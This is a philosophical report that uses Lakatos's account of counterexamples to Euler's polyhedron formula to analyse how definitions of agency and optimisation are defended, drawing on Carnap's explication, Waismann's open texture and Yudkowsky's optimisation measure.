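# How definitions of agency are defended against counterexamples

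## Euler's polyhedron formula and the responses to its counterexamples

Agency is the capacity to act, especially in pursuit of a goal. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have proposed many definitions of an agent, and of related terms such as optimiser, goal and rational choice. Critics usually test these definitions by looking for counterexamples, such as an object that meets the definition but seems not to be an agent, or an apparent agent that the definition excludes. Supporters can then abandon the definition, restrict it, deny that the example is genuine, redescribe the example, or accept the counterintuitive result.

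Nineteenth-century mathematicians had much the same choices when they found solids that violated Euler's polyhedron formula. Imre Lakatos (1963) classified and named their responses in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*. He opposed the "formalist" view, which identifies mathematics with formal systems, and held that mathematics grows through guesses, attempted proofs and criticism. His cases came mostly from geometry, so showing that one of his names fits a reply in a dispute about agency requires a separate argument.

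Lakatos's essay came out in four parts in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* in 1963 and 1964, and as a book in 1976, after his death. It is a dialogue in an imaginary classroom between a Teacher and pupils named after Greek letters. The pupils take positions that real mathematicians held, and several of them change sides. Lakatos called the dialogue a "distilled" history and put the real history, with names and dates, in the footnotes.

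### The conjecture and Cauchy's proof

A polyhedron is, roughly, a solid with flat faces and straight edges, such as a cube or a pyramid. Let V be the number of its vertices (corners), E the number of its edges and F the number of its faces. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that

V − E + F = 2.

A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A square-based pyramid has 5 vertices, 8 edges and 5 faces, and 5 − 8 + 5 = 2. The class conjectures that the formula holds for all polyhedra, and the pupils call a polyhedron "Eulerian" if it obeys the formula.

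The Teacher then presents a proof that Augustin-Louis Cauchy published in 1811. It has three steps.

1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow, with a surface of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on the blackboard. The cut removes one face and no vertex or edge, and the stretching changes none of the numbers. So V − E + F equals 2 for the polyhedron exactly when it equals 1 for the flat network. For the cube, 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
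2. Draw diagonals across the regions of the network until every region is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, and these cancel in the sum. The cube's network takes five diagonals, and 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time. Either one edge disappears along with the face, or two edges and a vertex do. The sum stays the same in both cases. At the end a single triangle remains, for which 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

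The sum for the flat network was therefore 1 all along, and the sum for the polyhedron was 2.

The Teacher uses "proof" to mean a thought experiment that breaks a conjecture into smaller claims, called lemmas, without guaranteeing that the lemmas are true. Here the lemmas are that the surface will lie flat once a face is removed, that each diagonal adds exactly one face, and that removing a triangle always follows one of the two patterns. Critics can now attack any of these three claims as well as the conjecture.

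This leads to a distinction between local counterexamples, which refute a lemma, and global counterexamples, which refute the conjecture itself. The same object can be both, or only one. Gamma, one of the pupils, points out that taking a triangle from the middle of the network removes a face and nothing else, which lowers the sum by 1. That refutes the lemma about triangles, but the cube still obeys Euler's formula, so the counterexample is local but not global.

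The Teacher repairs the lemma by allowing only the removal of triangles on the boundary. Gamma then removes eight of the cube's ten triangles in an order where the eighth takes away two edges and no vertex, leaving two separate triangles. The Teacher could answer that by "boundary triangle" he had meant one whose removal keeps the network in one piece. He declines, because he regards such an answer as a concealed change of position. He instead proposes a new lemma, that some order of removal keeps the sum unchanged down to the last triangle. Lakatos notes that H. Reichardt gave the first proof of this only in 1941.

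### The counterexamples

Alpha, another pupil, produces a global counterexample, and more follow. The nested cubes are a solid cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it. The Swiss mathematician Simon Lhuilier thought of this figure around 1812 after seeing crystals enclosed in other crystals in a mineral collection. The twin tetrahedra are two triangular pyramids that share only an edge or only a vertex. The "urchin", which Johannes Kepler described in 1619, is a spiky solid whose twelve faces are five-pointed stars that pass through one another. The picture frame is a rectangular frame with mitred corners, which have a line across them at the front and back. Later in the lesson, there are also a cylinder and a "crested cube", which is a large cube with a small one in the middle of its top face.

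| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, for comparison | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Nested cubes | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Twin tetrahedra with a common edge | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Twin tetrahedra with a common vertex | 7 | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| Urchin | 12 | 30 | 12 | −6 |
| Picture frame | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Cylinder | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Crested cube | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |

### Surrender and monster-barring

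Gamma responds to the nested cubes with surrender, which means giving up the conjecture because of a counterexample. He says that one counterexample refutes a general claim as well as ten do, so the class should drop the formula and try something else. The Teacher agrees that the conjecture as stated is false but objects to throwing out the proof with it, since people can learn something from a proof, in his sense, even when it fails to establish what its author wanted. He compares such a proof to Columbus's voyage, which missed India but still led to a discovery.

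Delta refuses to accept the counterexample, a response Lakatos calls monster-barring. The defender denies that the counterexample is a genuine case, usually by tightening a definition and claiming that this was always meant. The class has not yet defined "polyhedron". Gamma proposes that a polyhedron is a solid whose surface consists of polygonal faces, and the nested cubes fit that definition. Delta answers that a polyhedron is a surface made up of polygons, not a solid. By this definition, Gamma has shown the class two polyhedra, one inside the other, and Delta says they no more refute the formula than a pregnant woman refutes the claim that human beings have one head.

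From then on each new solid brings a new clause:

- The twin tetrahedra are connected surfaces, so Delta requires that exactly two polygons meet at every edge, and that one can get from any polygon to any other without passing through a vertex. The rule about edges excludes the twins with a common edge, where four faces meet. The rule about routes excludes the twins with a common vertex.
- Against the urchin, Delta says that the sides of a polygon may touch only at its vertices, so that a five-pointed star is not a polygon. Gamma replies that if one built the star from wooden rods and lifted one of them slightly, the sides would no longer cross.
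- Against the picture frame, Delta says that through any point in space there must be some plane that cuts a genuine polyhedron in a single polygon. Every plane through a point in the frame's opening cuts the frame in two separate pieces.
- Against the cylinder, whose only edges are two circles, Delta says that an edge has two vertices.

Real mathematicians proposed most of these clauses. August Ferdinand Möbius stated the rule about edges and routes in 1865. Ernest de Jonquières used the definition by surfaces and the test with planes in papers of 1890, which Lakatos treats as a source of many examples of the technique. The test with planes was meant to exclude one awkward case, but Lakatos notes that it also excludes some harmless dented solids that have no hole.

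Alpha eventually loses patience and asks why Delta does not just adopt a "Perfect Definition" of a polyhedron as a system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2. This would end the dispute, since any solid that broke the formula would also fail the definition. But the formula would then be true by stipulation, and it would give no information about a solid until someone had counted its vertices, edges and faces. Alpha is joking, but the footnotes cite mathematicians who came close to proposing this seriously. Ludwig Schläfli wrote in 1852 that the urchin was not a genuine polyhedron because it did not satisfy the formula. Richard Baltzer later wanted a special name for the "non-genuine" polyhedra that break it.

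Delta's own clauses have one advantage over the Perfect Definition. Anyone can check whether two faces meet at each edge without working out V − E + F, so a solid can still satisfy the definition and fail the formula, as the cylinder did until Delta added the clause about edges. The Perfect Definition rules out such counterexamples from the start.

The Teacher objects that Delta's method works too easily. A skilled defender can get rid of any counterexample by redefining "polyhedron", the terms in its definition, or the terms in the definitions of those terms. The Teacher calls such redefinitions ad hoc, meaning they remove a known counterexample and achieve nothing else. He thinks the error comes from Delta's belief that a proof must prove what it set out to prove, which leads Delta to examine the counterexample and never go back to the proof.

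### Exception-barring and monster-adjustment

Some mathematicians of the period accepted the counterexamples as genuine and still called the theorem true, "subject to exceptions". The pupil Sigma defends this view. Alpha and Delta, who agree on little else, both reject it because they think a general claim with exceptions is false.

Beta defends the formula more carefully. In exception-barring, the defender accepts the counterexample as genuine and restricts the claim to a domain that excludes it. At first Beta does this case by case. He says that the formula holds for all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels, which excludes the nested cubes and the picture frame. When the Teacher raises the twin tetrahedra, Beta also excludes polyhedra with "multiple structure". Alpha then mentions the urchin and Gamma the cylinder. The Teacher says he needs no more examples to make his point, because Beta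 cannot know that his list of exceptions is complete. In 1812–13, Lhuilier and his editor Joseph Gergonne were confident that they had listed every exception, but they had missed the twin tetrahedra, which Johann Hessel described twenty years later.

Beta responds with one large retreat, claiming only that the formula holds for all convex polyhedra, that is, those without dents or holes. Lakatos connects this strategy with Niels Henrik Abel, who in the 1820s restricted doubtful theorems about functions to the functions that a power series can express. The Teacher replies that Beta may have retreated too far. A cube with one corner pushed in is not convex, but the formula still holds for it. The dent bends three faces into two flat triangles each, so the solid has 8 vertices, 15 edges and 9 faces, and 8 − 15 + 9 = 2. Beta also cannot be sure that the formula has no exceptions among convex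 polyhedra. Finally, the Teacher objects that Beta chose convexity without consulting Cauchy's proof, in which none of the three steps depends on convexity.

The Teacher does accept some uses of the method. He describes mathematicians who first prove a theorem for a safe domain, then go through the proof to see which assumptions it used, and drop the others. He finds nothing wrong with starting from convex polyhedra and then discovering that convexity was unnecessary. Such a restriction is harmless as long as its author treats it as provisional.

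The third defender, Rho, says that there was never an exception. His method, monster-adjustment, is to redescribe the counterexample so that it agrees with the claim. Gamma saw the urchin's faces as twelve interpenetrating stars, but Rho sees only the visible surface, which consists of 60 small triangles with 90 edges and 32 vertices. Since 32 − 90 + 60 = 2, the urchin is Eulerian on his description. He treats the crested cube the same way. Its sum is 3 because the top of the large cube is a ring-shaped face surrounding the small cube, and Rho claims that hidden edges run across the ring and divide it into ordinary faces. The mathematician Matthiessen argued in 1863 that finding such hidden edges and faces could reconcile every apparent exception with the formula.

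Alpha accepts that the urchin can be read as triangles, but he thinks it can also be read as stars, and he asks why the class should admit only the reading that fits the formula. Rho can answer only by appealing to the formula itself, but he fairly points out that people call a grain of salt a cube even though its edges, like the urchin's hidden edges, exist only in an idealised reconstruction. Beta promises to think about that, but adds that the Teacher's criticisms of exception-barring also apply to Rho, who ignores the proof too. Lakatos's footnotes give an example of how completely a redescription can take hold. Louis Poinsot pointed out in 1809 that some star-polyhedra break the formula, but in 1858 he wrote that it holds for all polyhedra, stars included, without mentioning that he had changed his mind. Lakatos finds the explanation in the 1858 paper's opening remark, that the theory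 of polyhedra can be reduced to the theory of those with triangular faces.

### Lemma-incorporation

The Teacher's own method, lemma-incorporation, is to find the step of the proof that the counterexample breaks and make that step a condition of the theorem. He starts with the picture frame, which refutes the lemma about stretching because it will not lie flat on the blackboard after one face is removed. A rubber cube pumped full of air would swell into a ball, but a rubber picture frame would swell into a ring. The Teacher calls a polyhedron "simple" if it can be stretched flat once a face is gone, and he restates the theorem as V − E + F = 2 for every simple polyhedron. Nested cubes, twin tetrahedra and the urchin are not simple either, so this one condition excludes them too.

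Alpha then brings in the crested cube, which is simple and has a sum of 3. The Teacher concludes that the proof must contain another false lemma, and Beta, who had doubted the second step from the start, finds it there, in the drawing of diagonals. In a ring-shaped face, a line from the inner edge to the outer edge does not divide the face in two, so it adds an edge without adding a face. Beta suggests restricting the theorem to polyhedra with triangular faces. That would work, but it would also exclude the ordinary cube, for which the proof was fine. The false lemma was that any diagonal cuts a face in two. The Teacher calls faces with this property "simply connected", and the theorem becomes that V − E + F = 2 for every simple polyhedron whose faces are all simply connected.

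The cylinder is a harder case because its sum is 1, yet it appears to satisfy both conditions. If one removes the bottom, the rest can be stretched flat. Its faces have no vertices and therefore no diagonals, so it is vacuously true that every diagonal cuts a face in two. Alpha, who by now supports the Teacher's method, protests that the lemma about diagonals always contained a hidden clause that a face has at least one diagonal. Taken literally, this clause would exclude triangles, which have none. Another pupil, Theta, observes that Alpha is now doing to lemmas what he had mocked Delta for doing to definitions.

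Gamma treats the cylinder as a genuine refutation and openly adds the missing condition to the theorem. In the version the class uses later, the condition is that the edges of the faces end in vertices. Delta had proposed almost the same clause against the cylinder, but as the true meaning of "edge" rather than as an addition. The proof gives a reason for the condition, since nobody can triangulate a face that has no vertices.

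Openly announcing a new condition is not enough without that reason for it. Gamma says that any new lemma will do as long as the counterexample refutes it. Lambda replies that the class could then add "all polyhedra have at least 17 edges", which the cylinder violates. That condition would exclude the cylinder, but it would also exclude the cube. Lambda insists that the lemma must belong to the thought experiment. Without that requirement, he says, lemma-incorporation is no better than monster-barring with the definitions written out.

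### Concepts that come from proofs

The word "simple" now marks a class of objects that nobody had a reason to single out before Cauchy's proof. Lakatos calls such an idea a proof-generated concept, because its boundary depends on what the proof needs rather than on earlier usage. Omega, another pupil, worries that every added condition makes the theorem apply to fewer things. Pi answers that it also applies to more. A globe with a map of countries drawn on it was never a polyhedron in the old sense, because its faces are curved, but Cauchy's proof works on it unchanged, provided that no country completely surrounds another. The theorem is therefore about any surface on which one can carry out the proof's three steps, and Pi would prefer to drop the word "polyhedron" from it.

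Different proofs of Euler's formula produce different concepts of a polyhedron. Gergonne's proof, in the dialogue's modernised version, replaces one face with a camera lens and photographs the inside, so it applies to polyhedra in which some face gives a view of the whole interior. Adrien-Marie Legendre projected the surface outwards on to a sphere, which requires a point inside the solid from which the whole surface is visible. Cauchy's proof applies to a wider class than either. According to Lakatos, nineteenth-century authors spoke of several proofs of one theorem when they had several theorems, each with its own domain.

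Even Cauchy's class does not contain every Eulerian polyhedron. Like the urchin, the great stellated dodecahedron has twelve star-shaped faces and 30 edges, but it has 20 vertices, so 20 − 30 + 12 = 2. Cauchy's steps do not apply to it when it is treated as a star-polyhedron, but a later proof by Henri Poincaré accounts for it. So a concept that comes from a proof can be precise and useful and still leave out some cases of the regularity that prompted the search.

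### Who changed the concept

Up to this point the class has accused Delta of shrinking the concept of a polyhedron whenever it suited him. In the fourth part Pi argues that the critics had instead widened it. The mathematicians who first studied the formula had in mind convex solids and a few mildly dented ones. None of these had tunnels, cavities or ring-shaped faces, and for all of them the formula was true and the proof was sound. The critics then applied the word "polyhedron" to objects that these mathematicians had never considered, which Pi calls concept-stretching. On his account Delta's definitions all described the original concept. Delta kept adding clauses because the early definition by polygonal faces had a much larger extension than mathematicians had realised, meaning that it applied to many things outside that concept.

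Gamma admits that he was wrong to accuse Delta of secretly narrowing the concept. In a footnote, Lakatos calls Pi's account correct as a "rational history" of the subject but false as actual history, because Kepler had treated star-shaped solids as polyhedra long before Euler. Pi does not conclude that Delta should have won. Monster-barring preserves the old concept without adding to it. Beta explains the drawback, which is that someone who thinks only of the old solids will find every step of Cauchy's proof obvious and never learn that it depends on the surface being simple. Lakatos thinks Cauchy himself was in this position in 1811.

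Defenders of a definition can also stretch a concept, by accepting that an odd case falls under the definition and letting the concept broaden. Poinsot did this in geometry when he redefined "convex" so that his star-polyhedra would count as regular convex bodies.

Stretching a concept has no natural limit. Kappa, the sceptic of the class, says that every statement is true if its terms are read narrowly enough and false if they are read widely enough. He offers to refute even 2 + 2 = 4 with the example of two two-pound articles packed in a one-pound box, which make a five-pound parcel. Gamma objects that this is no longer addition and demands a rule that separates rational from irrational stretching. Delta replies that Gamma has now become a monster-barrer himself.

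Pi's earlier distinction between two kinds of counterexample helps a little with Gamma's demand. He separates those that an extended proof can produce or explain from those that merely result from applying a word more widely, which he calls freaks. Freaks deserve suspicion because they may belong to a different theory. Theta answers that they may also force mathematicians to find a new theory, and the dialogue gives no rule for telling in advance which freaks will do so.

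### The formula in topology

The picture frame stopped being an exception once mathematicians had a formula that predicted its value. In the dialogue, the pupil Zeta finds this formula by building solids out of Eulerian ones. Two U-shaped blocks, each with a sum of 2, have a total of 4. Gluing an end of one to an end of the other merges m pairs of vertices and m pairs of edges, where m is the number of sides of each end. These cancel in the sum, but two faces disappear, so the sum drops to 2 and the new solid is Eulerian. Gluing the remaining two ends together removes two more faces, which produces a picture frame with a sum of 0. Each further block attached at two places adds 2, takes away 4 and creates another hole, so for n blocks joined in this way, V − E + F = 2 − 2(n − 1).

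Topology, the study of properties that survive stretching and bending, has kept this result in the form

V − E + F = 2 − 2g,

where g is the number of holes. It holds for any closed orientable surface, meaning a connected surface of finite extent that has no boundary and two distinct sides, however one divides it into simply connected faces. A ball has g = 0 and a sum of 2, and a ring has g = 1 and a sum of 0. The number V − E + F is now called the Euler characteristic of the surface.

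The condition on the faces still matters. If one erases the mitre lines of the picture frame, its front and back each become a single ring-shaped face, and the frame appears to satisfy Euler's formula because 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. Sigma extends the formula to such cases by adding 1 for each missing edge, which also gives the crested cube its value of 2 + 1 = 3. Gamma considers this generalisation trivial and would rather draw the missing edges, which pleases Rho because it revives his old method. Topologists in effect took Gamma's side, and lost interest in ring-shaped faces when they classified surfaces.

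The treatment of cavities changed in the same way. Euler and Lhuilier had proved their results by cutting up solids, and a cavity complicates a solid. Cauchy's proof works on the surface, and a hollow cube has two separate surfaces, each with a sum of 2. Delta had answered the nested cubes by saying that Gamma had shown the class two polyhedra, not one, and this became the standard definition when the theory of surfaces replaced the theory of solids. Lakatos remarks in a footnote that a clause introduced as monster-barring had turned into a proof-generated concept, because mathematicians now had a theoretical reason to adopt it.

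## What is being defended when the target is a definition

Delta kept redefining "polyhedron" in order to protect Euler's formula. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) describes monster-barring in general as a way of exploiting vagueness in the concept that sets a conjecture's domain, such as "finite group" in Lagrange's theorem or "even number" in Goldbach's conjecture. In arguments about agency there is often no further claim to protect. Someone proposes a condition D, and critics attack the definition itself:

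x is an agent if and only if x satisfies D.

The evidence against such a claim is of a different kind. Delta never disputed the count of corners, edges and faces for the nested cubes, but a critic of D has no equivalent of that count. The critic describes a system that satisfies D and appeals to the judgement that it is not an agent.

Werndl (2009), in *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics*, agrees with Lakatos that monster-barring, exception-barring and monster-adjustment are inferior ways of answering counterexamples to a conjecture, because they ignore its proof. A bare definition of agency has no proof to ignore, so lemma-incorporation cannot be applied to it.

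It is not obvious that a definition can have a counterexample. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) compares definitions of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with abilities as broad as a person's) and holds that no result can refute a definition, because a definition is not an empirical hypothesis. Someone who says they will use "agent" for whatever satisfies a definition D cannot be wrong about their own usage, but they can be wrong that D serves a particular purpose, and a counterexample may be evidence that it doesn't.

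### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A definition of agency can fail to match the concept through over-inclusion, where it counts as an agent something that doesn't seem to be one, or under-inclusion, where it leaves out something that does.

The usual starting point in philosophy excludes too much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard conception explains action in terms of intentions, yet some beings that are incapable of intentional action seem to be agents. A very undemanding definition has the opposite problem. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, consider systems that merely respond to a stimulus with one of a fixed set of reactions. Nerve cells and motion-sensitive light switches do this, and few people would credit them with much agency.

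Narrowing a definition to exclude non-agents can also exclude some agents. Suppose a defender excludes the light switch by requiring agents to plan. The new definition also excludes the larva of a sponge, which has only a precursor to a nervous system and cannot plan. But the larva swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to anchor, and Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that it is an agent of a limited kind.

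Whether a definition includes too much also depends on whose usage it is supposed to fit. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) observes that AI researchers generally set much looser conditions for agency than people who study human behaviour do. A psychologist and an AI researcher could therefore disagree about whether a program is a counterexample even if they agreed on every fact about it.

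### Four jobs for a definition of agency

Some definitions of agency are meant to match considered judgements, which are the judgements a person still holds after learning how a system works and thinking about it. Such a definition should match these judgements in unusual cases as well as ordinary ones. Its "if and only if" is meant literally, so a single clear mismatch shows that the definition is false.

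**Explication.** The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used this term for replacing a vague concept with an exact one that does its work better. He called the old concept the explicandum and the new one the explicatum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* dates the term to 1945 and traces some of the idea to Karl Menger, a mathematician who had given topology an exact definition of dimension. Carnap's fullest account, in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), sets four requirements:

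- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one.
- Exactness: the rules for using it are precise enough to connect it with other scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: it helps in stating many general laws or theorems.
- Simplicity: it is as simple as the other three requirements allow.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, uses these requirements to compare six definitions of intelligence. Chen's example of a definition that fails on similarity is the time someone takes to run 100 metres, which is exact and simple but has too little to do with intelligence. But Carnap wrote that "considerable differences are permitted" between the old concept and the new one. His example was the everyday concept of a fish, which once included whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, which Carnap called Piscis,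 that excludes these animals. A whale is a counterexample to the claim that Piscis matches the old usage, but it gave zoologists no reason to abandon Piscis.

Carnap therefore thought that, strictly speaking, it made no sense to ask whether an explication was right or wrong, only whether it was satisfactory, or more satisfactory than another. A defender of D can then easily answer any counterexample by saying that an explication may depart from ordinary usage. Carnap's third requirement, fruitfulness, limits this reply. Zoologists gained general truths about the animals that remained, and a defender who gives up some similarity needs to point to a comparable gain.

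Carnap also advised people to decide which old concept they were trying to replace. He concluded that people arguing about probability had confused two concepts, the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an outcome. If "agent" is ambiguous in the same way, some supposed counterexamples rely on judgements about a different concept from the one being defined.

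A definition can serve as the hypothesis of a theorem, where it picks out the systems for which the proof works, as "simple" did in Cauchy's case. Werndl takes an example from Lakatos. The limit of a convergent sequence of continuous functions need not be continuous, but it is if the functions converge uniformly, meaning roughly that they approach the limit at a common rate everywhere. The theorem fails without uniform convergence, so mathematicians need the definition whether or not anyone finds it natural.

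A definition can serve more than one purpose, but serving one well does not mean it serves another. Werndl discusses Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, which measures the greatest average amount of information that a system can produce per step. It expresses an intuitive idea of randomness, and Andrey Kolmogorov also needed it to show that certain systems with the same spectral properties are not equivalent. Donald Ornstein's 1970 definition of a Bernoulli system (one equivalent to an endless series of independent throws of a die) restated an older definition without mentioning infinite sequences. Some philosophers later defended it as a direct expression of randomness. Werndl objects that their account fits only one of the definition's two conditions, and she describes a system that meets that condition without being a Bernoulli system.

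**Detecting dangerous systems.** Some people want a definition of agency to identify which AI systems to worry about. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* examines what makes a system an agent as part of assessing whether advanced AI would seek power. A definition that accurately captures how people ordinarily use the word "agent" may not help much with this. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), a post by jbkjr, discusses Daniel Dennett's proposal to treat something as an agent when attributing beliefs and desires to it makes it easier to predict. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that he agreed with most of the post but thought it understated how insufficient Dennett's approach is for AI alignment.

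### One sprinkler and four verdicts

An invented example shows how much a definition's purpose matters. Let D be the condition that a system scores each available option and takes the highest-scoring one. A garden sprinkler with low, medium and high settings measures soil moisture every evening. It looks up in a table how close each setting would bring the soil to a target moisture level, and picks the closest. The sprinkler satisfies D, but suppose everyone who understands how it works agrees that it is not an agent.

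The sprinkler counterexample refutes definition D if D is meant to match considered judgements. If D is an explication, the sprinkler shows that it departs somewhat from the ordinary concept of agency. Whether that matters depends on how D handles other cases and which general laws hold for everything that satisfies it.

Now suppose that D is the hypothesis of a theorem that a system satisfying D never chooses in a circle. For example, it will not take medium over low, high over medium and then low over high. To prove this, let s(x) be the score of option x. The first two choices mean that s(high) > s(medium) > s(low), so s(high) > s(low), and the system cannot then take low over high. This proof holds even if we judge that the sprinkler is not an agent.

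The sprinkler does refute the theorem, but for a different reason. Suppose that only two settings are available on any evening. The sprinkler may choose medium over low when the soil is fairly dry, high over medium when it is very dry, and low over high after rain, so its choices form a cycle. The proof relied on the scores staying the same from one choice to the next, but the sprinkler's scores change with the soil. Adding that assumption to the theorem as a condition fixes the problem. This is lemma-incorporation, which is possible here because there is a proof to repair.

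If D is a test for dangerous systems, the sprinkler is a false alarm that an inspector can quickly dismiss. Aguilera Briones similarly argues that a definition of AGI meant to trigger protective action early can reasonably tolerate false positives that would be unacceptable in one meant to settle whether AGI has arrived. But false positives must still be rare enough that people keep acting on the alarms.

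Some of these verdicts reverse when a definition is too narrow. For example, a program might break into computer networks by learned habit, without ever scoring its options. A safety inspector relying on D would miss this program, which could be disastrous. The theorem about circles would be unaffected, because it covers only systems that satisfy D.

### Open texture

The sprinkler example assumed that everyone agreed, but with unfamiliar systems there may be no settled usage to agree on. Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher associated with the Vienna Circle, introduced the term "open texture" in his 1945 paper *Verifiability* for the possibility that a concept's established use does not settle a case nobody foresaw. He asked what people would say about a creature that looked and behaved like a cat but later grew to a gigantic size, or about a substance that passed every chemical test for gold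 but emitted a new kind of radiation. People use the words "cat" and "gold" without trouble in daily life, but past use does not settle whether the words apply in these cases.

Waismann distinguished open texture from ordinary vagueness. People can make a vague word such as "heap" more precise by adding a rule, for example a minimum number of grains. But people cannot write rules that cover every kind of case that might arise, so even a precise word keeps its open texture.

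Past usage of the word "agent" may not settle whether it applies to robotic vacuum cleaners. Chai and Railton describe one that learns a map of a room, checks the floor for dust from time to time and switches itself on or off. English speakers had no reason to decide whether such a machine was an agent before anyone could build one. If usage does leave the case open, a definition that includes the vacuum cleaner and one that excludes it both fit the earlier concept, and choosing between them is partly a decision. A defender who says that the word always excluded such machines, as Delta said about polyhedra, is then claiming more than past usage can support.

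### Whether intuitions about cases are evidence

Philosophers often call an immediate judgement about a case an intuition, and they disagree about how much intuitions can show. The argument for relying on them is that a definition meant to match a concept has to match the judgements of people who have mastered that concept. Philosophers have rejected well-established definitions on this basis. In 1963, for example, Edmund Gettier described two cases in which someone has a justified true belief but seems to lack knowledge, because the belief is true by luck. Most philosophers concluded that knowledge is not simply justified true belief.

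Agent foundations, the mathematical study of agents for the sake of AI safety, has a related dispute. Altair, in *Agent foundations*, says that researchers are still looking for the right mathematical objects but already have enough experience of agents to find them. He thinks they lack understanding of what they already know, and he sees no use for experiments in his own work. He compares this work to Alan Turing's on computability, which did not depend on experiments. A long reply to his post objects that only experiments can show whether a mathematical framework describes anything real, and that humans and current AI systems can both be tested. It adds that computation may be unusual in having such a neat formal theory. Altair is defending experience in general rather than verdicts on borderline cases, but the objection applies to those verdicts too.

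A particular weakness of judgements about agency is that simple cues can trigger them. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle. Nearly all the viewers described the shapes as people or animals that chased, fought or hid. This shows that something can look very much like an agent without being one. It does not show that the viewers' considered judgements were mistaken, because they knew they were watching geometrical figures. People also disagree, and the same chatbot can seem to be an agent to one user and not to another. Specialists may agree more often, but some of that agreement could come from training in the theory under test.

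How much these objections matter depends on which of the four jobs the definition is meant to do. People's considered judgements are direct evidence about a concept they share. For an explication, they bear only on how similar the new concept is to the old one, and for a theorem they are irrelevant. They are also a poor guide to which systems are dangerous, since a system that nobody would call an agent might still do great harm.

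### Whether agency needs a single definition

Chai and Railton describe agency along seven dimensions rather than looking for a canonical definition. The dimensions are representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Each comes in degrees, so a system has a profile instead of a yes-or-no classification, and critics and defenders no longer have to argue over the boundary between agents and non-agents. A light switch scores very low, and a sponge larva somewhat higher.

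Some of the difficulty remains, because each dimension needs a definition too. Someone can ask whether the sprinkler has a goal, or only a number in its memory that its designer thinks of as a goal. Chai and Railton also deny that every system is an agent, contrasting the larva with a grain of sand tossed about by a current, so they still need a way to set a lower limit on agency.

*We are confused about agency*, a post on the culture of agent foundations, defends a similar pluralism by comparing agency with life. Living things share some principles, such as evolution, and many mechanisms, but are also very diverse. Its author thinks that expected utility maximisation, the theory that an agent picks the option with the best average outcome weighted by probability, works well for ideal agents, but he sees no reason to expect an equally clean theory for bounded agents, which have limited time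 and computing power. One critic replied that flaws in a theory usually mean a better one exists. Another pointed out that people could have made much the same argument about biology before Darwin.

The two sides therefore disagree about whether a unified theory of bounded agents exists. Such a theory might settle borderline cases, as zoology settled whether whales are fish, and one definition could eventually serve several purposes. Without such a theory, it would be reasonable to keep different definitions for different purposes. Neither side proved its view, but a definition can be judged by whether it serves its author's purpose without settling that question.

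### Earlier uses of Lakatos outside mathematics

*Mathematical Monsters* (2019) notes that people outside mathematics also practice monster-barring, winning arguments by adjusting definitions to exclude awkward cases. At least one episode in discussions of artificial intelligence looks similar. According to *Computational Modeling and Consciousness* (2023), Microsoft researchers who studied the language model GPT-4 revised the definition of intelligence to include abilities that GPT-4 lacked, such as planning. But they also credited GPT-4 with a form of general intelligence, so they did not exclude it as Delta excluded the nested cubes.

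Longmire's *The AGI Mirage* applies Lakatos's later theory of research programmes to definitions of AGI. On that theory, a programme is degenerating if its supporters keep adjusting it to fit known problems without predicting anything new. Longmire argues that AGI's supporters have done this by repeatedly weakening the definition. The post is weak support for that claim, because the website LessWrong automatically rejected it under its rules against AI-assisted writing, and because two of the changes it lists made the standard harder to meet: dismissing the Turing test once language models could pass informal versions of it, and replacing one set of puzzles with a more difficult set.

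No earlier work appears to apply the responses in *Proofs and Refutations* to definitions of agency. The classification of replies in the following sections as monster-barring, exception-barring or lemma-incorporation is therefore this report's own, unless the text credits it to a source.

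## Bottle caps, livers and the definition of optimisation by results

Many accounts of agency rely on optimisation, which means steering towards outcomes that rank highly by some standard. The simplest definition is based only on results. A system S optimises a goal G if G is achieved far better than it would be if S did not exist or acted randomly. What happens inside S makes no difference, so the definition can apply to a person, a program or a process such as natural selection.

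### Yudkowsky's measure

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, showed how to put a number on results. One needs an ordering of the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a way to measure how large any set of outcomes is. For a finite list, counting is enough. The optimisation power of a process, in bits, is then

−log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all possible outcomes).

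If 1,024 outcomes are possible and a process achieves the best one, it scores 10 bits. If it achieves the fourth best, it scores 8 bits, because four outcomes are at least as good and 4/1,024 is 1/256. A result that only one random try in a million would match scores 19.9 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) adds a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. This brings the measure close to the definition by results, because both compare what happened with what would have happened anyway.

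Yudkowsky realised that the formula alone makes it too easy to credit something with optimisation. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips is one of about a billion, so someone who claims that a mind wanted exactly that sequence can credit that mind with 30 bits. He therefore required that referring to a mind's preferences and power should shorten the total description of what one observes, and that there should be no better description that leaves out optimisation. If "it always lands heads" predicts everything a coin does, nobody needs to suppose that the coin wants to land heads. Yudkowsky called this requirement epistemic because it depends on what the observer can predict. On his view, it is useful to describe something as optimising when one can predict a narrow final outcome but not the steps that lead to it.

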